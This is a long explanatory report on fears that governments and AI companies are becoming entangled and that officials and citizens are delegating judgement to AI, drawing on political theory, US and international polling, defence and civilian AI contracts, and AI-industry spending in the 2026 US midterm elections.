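# Fears that governments will merge with AI companies, and the transfer of public and private judgement to machines

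## Two fears about AI and government, and the terms for stating them

Artificial intelligence has raised two separate fears about who governs. The first is that governments and AI companies may grow together until nobody can tell public authority from private power. The second is that voters, officials and private individuals may let AI systems make their decisions for them. People often voice both fears together, but either could come true without the other. A welfare ministry could write its own software for deciding claims, without involving an AI company, and claimants would still depend on a machine's judgement. Conversely, a government could buy half the shares in an AI company whose chatbot nobody trusts with important decisions.

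The two fears are connected because private companies own most of the AI systems that people consult, and some of those companies sell to governments, lobby them and are regulated by them. An official who accepts a chatbot's recommendation on a visa defers both to the machine and to whoever trains it and sets its rules. If the company behind the chatbot is close to the state, people in government may gain influence over the judgement citizens need to hold government to account. This is one route to power concentration, meaning that control over decisions, force or wealth passes to fewer people, who are harder to remove.

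Writers from different political camps fear a merger of government and AI companies, but they disagree about whether the government or the companies are the danger. On the left, the journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the state to seize the AI companies. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he describes AI as a dangerous enterprise "embedding itself within the Security State". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears the remedy Ackerman proposes. In the institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Thierer argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or state ownership, always in the name of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth.

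### Capture, coercion and mutual dependence

That disagreement is easier to follow once "merger" is split into three relations.

Capture means that a company or industry steers the public body whose job is to govern it. A clear example would be a government office for testing AI models that hires its staff from the AI companies and lets those companies write the tests. Real cases are less clear. Jańczuk (2026), in *Threats and Opportunities of Technocracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, became a special government employee in January 2025 to advise the US federal government. The appointment gave a man with large interests in federal decisions a position from which to influence them, but to prove capture, one would have to show that he steered the decisions of agencies that regulate or pay his companies.

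In state coercion of companies, by contrast, a government uses contracts, threats or emergency law to make a company serve its aims. A defence ministry might tell an AI company that it will lose all its government business unless it drops its rule against using its models for surveillance. The company is the weaker party here, and a watchdog that looked only for corporate lobbying would miss the coercion.

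Mutual dependence, or entanglement, does not require bad intent on either side. Government and companies come to rely on each other through money, contracts, staff, ownership or pressure, and each then has reasons to protect the other. Share ownership is the clearest example. In June 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that Washington might become a part-owner. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump's AI ownership plan would make 'George Orwell blush'* (2026), President Donald Trump was considering the idea by July, and populists of left and right had praised it, as had the AI companies themselves. Michael Bloomberg, the media owner and former mayor of New York, objected that the plan would turn Washington from a regulator into an investor with a profit motive, and so lead to "cronyism".

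Bloomberg's objection applies even if no one is corrupt. A treasury that holds AI shares loses money when a safety rule delays a product, and a company partly owned by the treasury can hope for help in a bad year. A public wealth fund, a state-run fund that would hold shares in AI companies for the public, could create the same problem, though much would depend on how far ministers could interfere with it.

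One arrangement can contain all three relations, since a government's shares in a company may give ministers leverage over it and also give it an ally in the cabinet. The distinction still matters when choosing remedies. Strict lobbying rules help against capture but not coercion, while strong legal protection for companies against the state helps against coercion but may further weaken a captured regulator.

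### From the military-industrial to the tech-industrial complex

Americans have worried about such a union since well before AI mattered commercially. In his farewell address on January 17, 1961, President Dwight Eisenhower said that the United States had no armaments industry until the Second World War, and that manufacturers of civilian goods made weapons when the country needed them (National Archives, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*). The Cold War, he said, had forced the country to create "a permanent armaments industry of vast proportions". He added that three and a half million people worked directly in the defence establishment, and that the country spent more each year on military security than the net income of all its corporations.

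Eisenhower called the need for a huge military and a huge arms industry "imperative", but he worried that the two together, which he named the military-industrial complex, would acquire "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought", over government. The word "unsought" covers influence that grows out of size and shared interest, without a plot.

In a less famous passage that is more relevant to AI, Eisenhower observed that research had become costly and that the federal government paid for a growing share of it, so that a government contract was becoming "virtually a substitute for intellectual curiosity". He feared that federal money would dominate the nation's scholars, but also that public policy could become "captive of a scientific-technological elite". The speech therefore described early versions of all three relations: an arms industry and a military that depended on each other,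 a state with power over researchers, and experts with power over the state.

President Joe Biden borrowed the phrase in his own farewell address on January 15, 2025. In *'I Want to Warn the Country'*, Biden (2025) said that an oligarchy of extreme wealth was taking shape in America, quoted Eisenhower on "the disastrous rise of misplaced power", and said he was equally concerned about "the potential rise of a tech-industrial complex". Eisenhower's complex consisted of the armed forces and their suppliers, but Biden went on to talk about misinformation, a crumbling free press and social media companies giving up on fact-checking. These are complaints about private power over public debate more than about government contracts.

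On AI, Biden said that "the people must govern", and in the next sentence that America, and not China, must lead the world in developing it. Those two aims are in tension, because the race with a foreign rival gives a government a strong reason to draw close to its AI companies, much as the Cold War gave Eisenhower's government a reason to draw close to the arms industry. Both addresses are warnings from presidents who had seen the relationship from the inside, but neither is evidence that a merger took place.

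### Populism, technocracy and the wish for machine rule

The worry about handing over judgement raises the question of who would want a machine to govern. The common guess that populists would, because they despise politicians, is shaky, and comparing populism with technocracy helps show why.

Populism is the view that politics is a struggle between a virtuous people and a corrupt elite, and that the people's will should prevail. Technocracy is rule by those judged to have the best knowledge, whether or not anyone voted for them. In *Will vs. Reason*, the political scientist Daniele Caramani (2017) compares the two as ideal types, deliberately pure versions that no real party matches exactly. He contrasts both with party government, in which parties offer rival programmes and voters choose among them, then reward or punish the winners at the next election.

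In Caramani's account, populists and technocrats differ over how to discover what is good for a country. Populists look to the will of the people, although in practice their leaders often decide what that will is. Technocrats look to expertise and scientific procedure. Populist leaders therefore assume that voters know what they need, and mobilise them, while technocrats assume that voters lack the time, skill or information to know this, and leave them out. People trust populist leaders because "they are like us" and technocrats because "they are not like us".

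Yet both reject ordinary party politicians, and for similar reasons. Both assume that a country has a single, discoverable common interest, which makes bargaining between parties seem like obstruction by factions. Under both, little or nothing should stand between the people and their rulers. Both also leave little room for accountability, because voters would be punishing themselves by removing a leader who embodies the people, and they couldn't judge the experts if only experts can judge policy. Either view also weakens the case for courts and constitutional checks.

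Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti, in *Populism and Technocracy*, came to a similar conclusion through a close reading of Ernesto Laclau for the populist case and Pierre Rosanvallon for the technocratic one. They found that both theorists reject the idea that a policy is legitimate because parliamentary debate and elections produced it. Their examples from politics include Marine Le Pen, who campaigned in France as neither left nor right and against "European technocracy", and the former Italian prime minister Mario Monti, who presented himself as a pragmatist above party and blamed Europe's troubles on populist short-termism.

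Technocracy once had mass appeal. William Henry Smyth, a Californian engineer, coined the word in 1919 for a form of democracy in which the people would rule, with scientists and engineers as their servants. Two years later the economist Thorstein Veblen proposed in *The Engineers and the Price System* that the absentee owners of big business should give way to technicians and workers. Caramani reads such American theories as partly a response to the farmers' populism of earlier decades, which fits the view that technocracy and populism are rivals.

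The Great Depression gave these ideas an audience. In 1932 Howard Scott, who had led a short-lived group of engineers called the Technical Alliance after the First World War, helped to form a Committee on Technocracy at Columbia University. For a few months newspapers gave technocracy more attention than any other proposed cure for the slump. The committee broke up in January 1933, and Scott carried on with Technocracy Incorporated, which promised in a 1938 statement that there would be "no place for Politics or Politicians, Finance or Financiers". The organisation wanted to replace money with energy certificates. Jańczuk explains that citizens would spend these on goods priced by the energy used to make them. The certificates would expire, and nobody could trade them or give them away.

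The movement was losing public interest by the mid-1930s, and historians disagree about why. Some think Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal took away its appeal. William Akin blamed the technocrats for never working out a political theory for achieving the change they wanted. Jańczuk, drawing on the historian Howard Segal, points to the salutes, insignia and military bearing, which looked too much like fascism. She also thinks that AI has revived technocratic ideas. If so, the revival differs from the original movement. The technocrats of the 1930s meant to take industry away from its owners, whereas anyone who handed public decisions to a commercial AI system today would be relying on a privately owned product.

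In theory, populists have reasons both to favour and to oppose machine government. Contempt for politicians might make a machine attractive, since it belongs to no party and takes no bribes. But a populist who trusts leaders for being "like us" has little reason to trust software, or to accept a calculation by experts' tools as the will of the people. The idea of a "populist push" for machine government is therefore a hypothesis to test, and some of the best survey evidence points against it. Populists' praise for government shares in AI companies does not settle the matter either, because someone can want the public to own AI without wanting AI to govern. Ideal types cannot show what actual voters think, so in *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts* Caramani used citizens' attitudes to expertise, elites and politics to identify technocratic, populist and party-democratic groups in nine European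 democracies.

### Algocracy, assistance and delegation

Algocracy is government in which algorithms make public decisions, or settle them in practice. The sociologist A. Aneesh used the word for a way of organising people in which algorithms guide and limit what they do, as prices do in a market and laws and regulations do in a bureaucracy. The philosopher John Danaher later brought it into the debate about democratic legitimacy. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, he says that he intends the word to be neutral and does not mean computers seizing power for their own ends. His broad definition covers any system of governance in which algorithms collect and organise the data behind decisions, and so shape what the people inside the system can do.

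Under so broad a definition, a great deal of existing government already counts. Hence the need for a second distinction. Assistance is AI advising a person who decides; delegation is AI deciding in that person's place. Danaher adapts a finer scale from the debate about military drones and applies it to tax enforcement:

- With a human in the loop, the algorithm picks out taxpayers to audit only when an official asks it to.
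- With a human on the loop, it sorts through the data continuously and issues recommendations or even court summonses on its own, while officials choose whether to act on them.
- With the human out of the loop, everything is left to the machine.

The top of this list is assistance and the bottom is delegation. Problems arise in the middle, where an official still decides on paper. If that official has hundreds of cases a day and approves every recommendation, the algorithm is deciding the cases. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough, can turn assistance into delegation without anyone choosing it. Danaher adds that some systems rely on patterns too complex to put into human language, and even a diligent official who cannot understand the grounds for a recommendation is badly placed to overrule it. A job title is therefore a poor guide to who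 decides, whether it belongs to the civil servant who signs the form or to the AI system that Albania has named a minister.

The equivalent in private life is cognitive offloading, which means leaving to a tool mental work that one would otherwise do oneself. Most of it is harmless, such as using a calculator or a shopping list. It becomes a political matter when people leave it to a tool to weigh up a candidate or decide whether a news story is true.

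### Three grounds for accepting a decision

If an AI system makes a good decision, should people accept it? Scholars of the European Union, where officials far from voters make many of the rules, have useful terms for this question. In *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, Schmidt and Wood (2019) distinguish three grounds for accepting a decision. Input legitimacy rests on citizens having had a say and on governments responding to them. Output legitimacy rests on good results. Throughput legitimacy rests on whether those in charge must answer for what they do and whether the process between input and output is transparent, inclusive and open.

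An AI system that rules on disability benefits does well on output if it makes fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced. It does badly on input if parliament never debated its use. It fails on throughput if a rejected claimant cannot learn the reason or reach anyone with the power to reverse the decision. This last failing is a lack of contestability, the ability of those affected to challenge a decision and have it changed. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making (2020)* examined how the use of AI in EU decisions affects citizens' perceptions of each of these three grounds.

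Schmidt and Wood report a common view among scholars that two of the grounds, input and output, can make up for each other: good results may excuse a lack of participation, and voters may put up with bad results from a policy they approved. Good procedure cannot make up for failures in either. An appeals office and a clear explanation cannot justify a benefits system that keeps getting cases wrong, or one that citizens had no say in. But bad procedure can cast doubt on everything else. Few people would believe the benefits system's accuracy figures if nobody outside the company that built it could check them.

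## What surveys show about public fear of government ties to AI companies

Pollsters have seldom asked people whether they fear a merger of government and AI companies. Instead, they ask which of the two is the bigger threat, whether technology companies have too much influence, or whether the government regulates AI enough. Nearly all of these polls are American, and groups with a stake in the answers paid for several of them. The polls leave little doubt that most Americans worry about company power and want more regulation, but it is less clear what Americans think of the ties between companies and government.

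### Big Tech against big government

On June 12–15, 2026, Fox News asked registered voters whether Big Tech or big government was the greater threat to the country's future. *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52% chose Big Tech and 47% big government. In 2019, 35% chose Big Tech and 58% big government. Beacon Research, a Democratic firm, and Shaw & Company Research, a Republican one, ran the 2026 poll together. They drew 1,002 people at random from a national voter file and reached most of them by telephone, which makes this one of the sounder samples on the subject.

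The rise since 2019 in the share of voters naming Big Tech is better established than Big Tech's lead over big government. Each share has a margin of error of three points, so the five-point lead could be chance, but the 17-point rise is far too large to be. Donald Trump was president in both years, so the rise does not reflect a different president being in office. A small part of it may come from people who previously picked neither answer, whose share fell from 7% in 2019 to 1% in 2026. Very conservative voters still named big government over Big Tech by 11 points, and mothers did so by eight. Republicans and independents were about evenly divided.

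Fox's question made voters choose between the companies and the government, so it could not measure fear of a merger. A voter who believed the two had already joined forces would still have had to name one.

Other pollsters asked about company power without comparing it with government power. Scott Rasmussen surveyed 1,000 registered voters online for Napolitan News Service (2025) on July 23–24, 2025, and 59% said that AI gives more power to the companies that create it than to the people who use it. YouGov interviewed 1,275 adults on July 6–13, 2026, and 71% said that the big technology companies and their chief executives had too much power, while 2% said they had too little.

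The Little Tech Association paid for the YouGov poll, which first appeared in Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power*. The association's members are about 200 technology companies that want limits on the largest firms, and its biggest funders include the startup investor Y Combinator and the review site Yelp. Such companies could gain from antitrust action against their larger rivals, which 68% of respondents supported and 3% opposed. The sponsor's interest helps explain why the poll focused on the power of large companies, but it doesn't make the figures wrong, and the Fox result is consistent with them.

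Fewer than one in five respondents trusted Big Tech to manage the development of AI, and nearly half trusted none of the institutions the survey listed, which included Congress, the Trump administration, state and local politicians, and small businesses.

### Closeness, influence and contracts

The poll question closest to asking about a merger comes from a Morning Consult survey of 1,800 registered voters on December 17–19, 2025. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against the power of the largest technology companies, paid for it. Respondents chose between two statements about the administration (Tech Oversight Project, *National Tracking Poll*, 2025). 54% chose the statement that it was "too close to Big Tech and often prioritizes tech companies' interests", 26% chose the statement that it was not too close and did what was best for the country, and 20% were unsure.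 When asked "Do you think tech companies have too much influence in Washington?", 61% said yes and 19% said no.

Each of the paired statements combines two claims, so someone who thought the administration was close to the companies, and that this was good in a race with China, had no statement to choose. Both statements also name the Trump administration, so people who disliked Trump could have given the same answer as people who disliked the ties. Question order may also have affected the answers. If respondents saw the questions in the published order, they had just considered seven possible effects of AI, five of them harmful, and then a White House dinner for technology executives.

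Two accounts of the poll made stronger claims than its question supports. When the pollsters asked who benefits most from the president's AI policies, 49% said Big Tech, 13% government agencies and another 13% either families or workers. Tech Oversight Project's *Majority of Americans Question Trump's Cozy Relationship with Big Tech* (2026), the sponsor's press release, described the 49% as believing that Trump is "doing Big Tech's bidding". Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026) likewise said they thought he was carrying out a pro-Big Tech agenda. But respondents who answered "Big Tech" may have meant only that the companies benefit, which can happen without the companies asking for the policies.

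In August 2026, a more dramatic claim circulated that a large majority of poll respondents had supposedly accused AI companies of buying influence over government and elections. AInauten News' *Poll Finds Overwhelming Majority Disgusted by Trump's Relationship With AI Industry* (2026) summarised the poll but gave no figures, sample or sponsor, so the summary cannot count as evidence.

Worry about AI companies' political influence stands out less when pollsters also ask about other industries. For *Influence on Politics* (2026), Navigator Research, a project of two Democratic polling firms, surveyed 1,000 registered voters from an opt-in online panel on April 23–27, 2026. It asked which groups and industries on a list most concerned them for "having too much influence on U.S. politics". Technology and AI companies were among the top three choices of 34% of respondents, behind oil and gas companies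 (40%), about level with drug and health insurance companies (35%) and Wall Street (32%), and ahead of the defence industry (24%).

The AI figure varied little by party, at 36% among Democrats and 34% among Republicans who support Trump's MAGA movement. Concern about oil and gas varied more, at 47% among Democrats and 26% among the same Republicans. When Navigator asked about kinds of people instead of industries, "billionaire CEOs" came first, at 52%, so some of the anxiety about AI companies may be anxiety about billionaires in general. An earlier Navigator report, *Americans View Tech CEO Influence in the Trump Administration as a Negative* (Cousens, 2025), found that 74% thought Elon Musk and other technology executives had influence in the administration, and that majorities called their involvement a bad thing. It came out in March 2025, while Musk held his government post.

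Pollsters rarely ask about government contracts, a more specific tie to AI companies than influence. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, written for the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, reports what voters thought of the federal government giving major technology companies multi-billion-dollar contracts to deploy AI in areas such as law enforcement and immigration. More voters disapproved than approved of every use the pollsters asked about. Voters also said, by 54% to 15%, that technology executives should stay out of politics entirely.

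Of these results, Harbath's comes closest to measuring opinion about government ties to AI companies, because it concerns a company that the state pays as a supplier. But someone who objects to AI in immigration enforcement might object just as much if civil servants had written the software. To separate objections to the use from objections to the company's involvement, a pollster would have to describe the same use to everyone and vary only who built the system.

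### Trust, party and the demand for regulation

Whether people trust the government with AI depends heavily on who governs. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, surveyed US adults on February 17–23, 2026, and compared the answers with those from 2024. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the shares with little or no confidence, counting people who lean towards a party as its supporters:

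| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Donald Trump in 2026. Democrats' doubts about government regulation rose by 20 points between the two surveys, while Republicans' doubts fell by nine. One would expect this if many people take "the U.S. government" to mean "the current administration".

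The overall figure for companies did not change, but the gap between the parties grew from almost nothing to 12 points. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026) reports the same split in a separate ranking of company reputations, where OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, compared with one point in 2024. Voters may have begun to see AI companies as allies of the Republican administration and to judge them accordingly. If so, the companies' closeness to government is already shaping opinion of them, although respondents were not asked about it. Other causes, such as Democrats worrying more about jobs, could produce the same pattern.

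Support for regulation is steadier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a national sample twice in 2026 whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Between February 17 and March 20, 65% of 1,330 adults said too little. Between June 16 and July 19, 68% of 1,320 adults did. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the change as not statistically significant, even though 1,241 people took part in both surveys, which makes them easier to compare. In the second survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said too little, and only 8% of the whole sample said too much.

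The centre's figures for independents warrant caution. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's report on the first wave, puts the share of independents who said "too little" at 72%, but the later report puts it at 61% for the same wave. The later report counts people who gave no party as independents, which may explain the gap. The group also had only 162 people.

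In the first wave, the centre also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat whom Trump defeated in 2024, would have done better than Trump on each of eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That partisan gap of 65 points is large, but it was the smallest for any of the eight issues.

The newest large survey found even more support for regulation. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), by Allison Agsten and Wändi Bruine de Bruin of the University of Southern California (USC), reports on 2,980 Americans from a nationally representative panel. USC's Center for Climate Journalism and Communication surveyed them in October 2026 for a podcast series about AI, data centres and trust. The survey found that 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 78% said it was doing too little to regulate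 data centres. On AI, 86% of Democrats, 68% of Republicans and 73% of people who use AI every day held this view. These figures are not good evidence of a rise since the summer, because a different team surveyed a different panel then.

Ipsos polls for the news agency Reuters in the same autumn linked the complaint to named politicians. In October, most voters thought that neither the administration nor Congress took the risks of AI seriously enough, and they wanted new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). In November, 56% of registered voters disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*. These figures don't show whether voters disapproved because they thought Trump was too friendly to the companies or because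 they thought he interfered with them too much.

### An experiment in seven countries

A known weakness of direct questions about regulation is that respondents can say the government should do more without giving anything up. They can ask for safety, innovation, strong government and free companies all in one interview. A conjoint experiment makes them choose. Researchers describe two imaginary policies, each a random combination of features, and ask which one the respondent prefers. Respondents don't have to say which feature mattered. After thousands of choices, the researchers calculate how often people picked policies with a given feature, averaging over the other features. If nobody cares about a feature, people will pick policies that include it about half the time.

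Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their imaginary policies had three features, with two options for each:

- The aim was either public safety or innovation.
- Authority lay either with governments or with technology companies regulating themselves.
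- The rules were either national or international.

Respondents read a balanced account of the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. They then compared pairs of policies for each area and rated every policy from 1 to 7.

Safety mattered most to people, who chose safety-first policies 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones (about 56% to 44%). They also preferred government authority to company self-regulation, but only by about 3 points (roughly 51.5% to 48.5%).

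Even this small preference appeared in only four of the seven countries: China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Indians and South Africans showed no clear preference, and Brazilians leaned slightly towards company self-regulation, so it would be risky to assume that American opinion holds elsewhere. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look to private bodies where the state is less equipped to govern complex technology. This fits the results in Brazil and South Africa but remains a conjecture.

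Respondents also had no clear preference between governments and companies for AI in the workplace, but they favoured governments for policing and warfare. The state is the main user of AI in those two areas, so government authority there means that the state supervises itself, with tools it has probably bought from a company. People who feared a merger of state and industry might have been expected to hesitate over this arrangement, though respondents may simply have thought that companies should not make rules for armies.

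Support for regulating AI was not linked to people's trust in government or their position on the left–right scale, but it was higher among those who saw AI as a serious risk. Respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs preferred government authority over company authority more strongly than other respondents did, so wanting the state in charge of AI is not specific to people who resent elites.

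The survey company Dynata recruited the samples to match each country's adults by age, gender and education, but they may not match in other ways. The experiment also offered a starker choice than real policy does. Each policy gave authority to either governments or companies, never both, even though entanglement would arise where they share it.

### Half the stock of the AI companies

In July 2026 news outlets reported that most Americans wanted the public to own half of the big AI companies. The finding came from the survey company Verasight, which polled 1,690 US adults on June 18–29 and named no outside sponsor. The poll asked about Senator Bernie Sanders' proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund "owned by the American public". Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports 69% support among a randomly selected part of the sample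 that read a version without Sanders' name. In that group, 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans were in favour. Among those told the proposal was Sanders', support was 64% overall and 48% among Republicans.

The headline number therefore comes from only part of the sample. If about half the respondents saw each version, the margin of error for each group is about four points, and the five-point difference between the versions with and without Sanders' name could be due to chance. A clear majority in each group favoured the idea.

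Wording probably matters more than the senator's name. "Owned by the American public" sounds pleasant and leaves out who would appoint the fund's managers or vote its shares. Schena (2026) described the same proposal as a transfer to "a government-run fund", a phrase that a suspicious voter might like less. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, wrote of "forcing" companies to hand over stock where Verasight used "require", though she listed survey wording among the reasons for caution. Nobody told respondents how such a transfer might affect investment, or that a government with a large holding would profit when the companies did. The 69% is good evidence that the idea appeals to people on first hearing, but it is unclear how much support would remain after a campaign against it.

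### Fearing companies and wanting more state control

In these polls, the public distrusts its government, wants that government to control the AI companies more tightly, and likes the idea of a public fund owning half of them. Many people must hold more than one of these views. In the USC survey, 78% said the government was doing too little to regulate data centres, and 59% did not trust the national government at all to act in society's interest on data centres. The two shares add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents must have held both opinions. On the same trust question, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all, so at least 30% had no trust in either the government or the companies.

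The two opinions are consistent as long as "control" means regulation. A tenant can think little of the city's housing inspectors and still want them to visit the landlord more often, because they may be the only people with the power to enter, and voters can replace the mayor who appoints them. Verasight's results suggest that many people likewise want the government to have the final say without much faith that it will use it well. Only 30% trusted the US government more than the AI company Anthropic to judge whether a model is safe, and 14% trusted Anthropic more, so a majority chose neither. Yet 49% wanted the government to have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies about safety, and 15% wanted the companies to have it.

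Fear of capture can strengthen the demand for rules written by someone other than the companies. Just 9% of Verasight's respondents thought that AI companies' own proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43% thought the companies designed them mainly to benefit themselves. The most popular measures didn't require trust in either the companies or the government. 89% of respondents wanted companies to publish their safety test results, and 89% wanted independent reviewers to examine the most powerful models. Fewer, though still 81%, wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous system.

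People also seem to distinguish a government that restrains companies from one that commandeers them. In a poll that Demand Progress published during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 53% of voters said the government should not be able to compel AI companies to give it unrestricted access to their technology for military operations.

Support for public ownership is harder to reconcile with a fear of closeness. The share of voters who called the administration too close to Big Tech in December 2025 and the share of adults who backed the stock transfer in June 2026 add up to well over 100%. The samples differed, but unless opinion changed sharply in between, some Americans hold both views. A government that owned half the stock would be closer to the companies than dinners or donations could make it. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026)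 raises an objection close to Bloomberg's but does not oppose such a fund outright.

Supporters may object to companies steering the government and see ownership as a way for the government to steer the companies instead. Or they may picture a fund that pays dividends to citizens and that no president can control. A pollster could also ask a random half of the sample whether they would still support a fund that the current administration controlled.

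## How money, contracts, staff and shares tie governments to AI companies

Voters told Morning Consult that the administration was too close to Big Tech, but the pollsters had not described the ties between them. Some of those ties are weak. For example, a supplier has little hold over a ministry that can switch to another chatbot next year. Dependence grows as a tie becomes harder to end, and that difficulty varies greatly between contracts, campaign donations, jobs, shareholdings and promises made at the White House.

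### Contracts and lock-in

In June and July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI, though it did not commit to spending the full amount. The department gets advanced models and engineers to adapt them, and the companies get revenue and experience of military work. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the American AI market's 2025 revenue at $41 billion. Even if the department spent the full $800 million in a single year, that would be about 2% of the market's revenue, so the companies that make the best-known models could survive without the department's money.

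Palantir would find it much harder. The company builds the platforms on which agencies combine their data and run AI models, and governments supplied more than half of its revenue in 2024. In the summer of 2025 the US Army merged 75 contracts involving Palantir into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The agreement gives the Army discounts and less paperwork, and puts Palantir in a strong position throughout that period.

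US civilian agencies have paid some AI companies almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole US government, arranged for agencies to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots for a year for $1. Google charged 47 cents per agency. At those prices, the companies gain mainly by getting officials used to a product before anyone has to pay full price. Britain's health service signed a larger contract in 2023, when NHS England agreed to pay a group led by Palantir up to £330 million over seven years to connect hospital data.

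A customer becomes locked in when switching suppliers would cost more than staying with the current one. With a data platform, much of that cost comes from joining up old records. The supplier's engineers link dozens of databases and decide what counts as one patient, one vehicle or one suspect. The agency normally still owns its records, but the links, definitions and alerts may work only inside the supplier's software. A new supplier would have to rebuild them while the hospital or army unit carried on working.

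Secret work narrows the choice of supplier further. The supplier's employees need security clearances, its premises need approval, and its software needs authorisation for each level of classified network, which can take many months. If only one company's model is authorised to run on a secret network, the ministry may be legally free to cancel the contract but have no replacement ready.

Staff training also makes an AI system harder to replace. Analysts learn what the system does well and where it fails, and managers write procedures around it. A new model makes different mistakes, so the agency has to test it and retrain people before relying on it. If the agency has lost the employees who knew how to do the work without the system, it can't simply go back to the old method either.

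Language models are easier to replace than the platforms they run on, since they take instructions in ordinary language and a cloud service can offer several side by side. The Pentagon kept some bargaining power by hiring four developers at once. A developer that leaves loses both the contract and approvals that took time to win. Other customers may also hesitate if the government calls it unreliable, a danger that became real in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

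### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Political donations are a looser exchange, because donors cannot lawfully buy a promise. They hope to elect legislators who will write the rules they want. In the United States, they can give to a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates.

Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, says AI companies joined other businesses in giving millions of dollars to Trump's inauguration after he abandoned the customary limits on such gifts. It argues that the gifts led to influence over policy, and that the AI industry then sought influence in Congress.

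Two rival networks led the spending on the congressional elections. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. The network depends on very few people, and all of the $25 million that Leading the Future itself raised in the first quarter of 2026 came from those two investors and their firm, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

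The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic announced in February that it was giving $20 million to a related nonprofit, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)). Anthropic did not allow its money to be spent on elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million (Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026)).

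The AI industry's political money went to both sides of the debate over regulation. By late June, groups that favour safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the year's elections, and groups that favour looser rules had spent $22 million, according to a tally that Fortune (2026) cites.

Estimates of the AI industry's political spending differ because they count different things. Campaign Legal Center's figure of more than $180 million covers gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. Stan's figure of $79 million covers what AI super PACs spent on 68 House and Senate seats. Part of the difference is money that was not spent, including just over $20 million that Leading the Future had left at the end of the campaign. Another part went to state politics, including a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.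 *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a third figure, $250 million, which also counts the cryptocurrency industry.

Voters who saw the advertisements could easily have missed the connection with AI. Leading the Future works through one committee for each party, and had moved $10 million to each by the end of June (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)). *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. The Democratic committee praised a Utah candidate because he "fought back against MAGA", while another advertisement promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican who went on to win his primary, as a "MAGA warrior". The Republican committee spent about $372,000 on a Gober advertisement that did not explicitly mention AI (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

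The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary for Congress in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future's record elsewhere was weaker than it looked. Of the 28 candidates it had backed by the summer, 25 had won their primaries. White describes a strategy, used in both industries, of spending small sums on near-certain winners to earn their loyalty and raise the committee's win rate. Shortly before the general election, Sledge calculated from federal records that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

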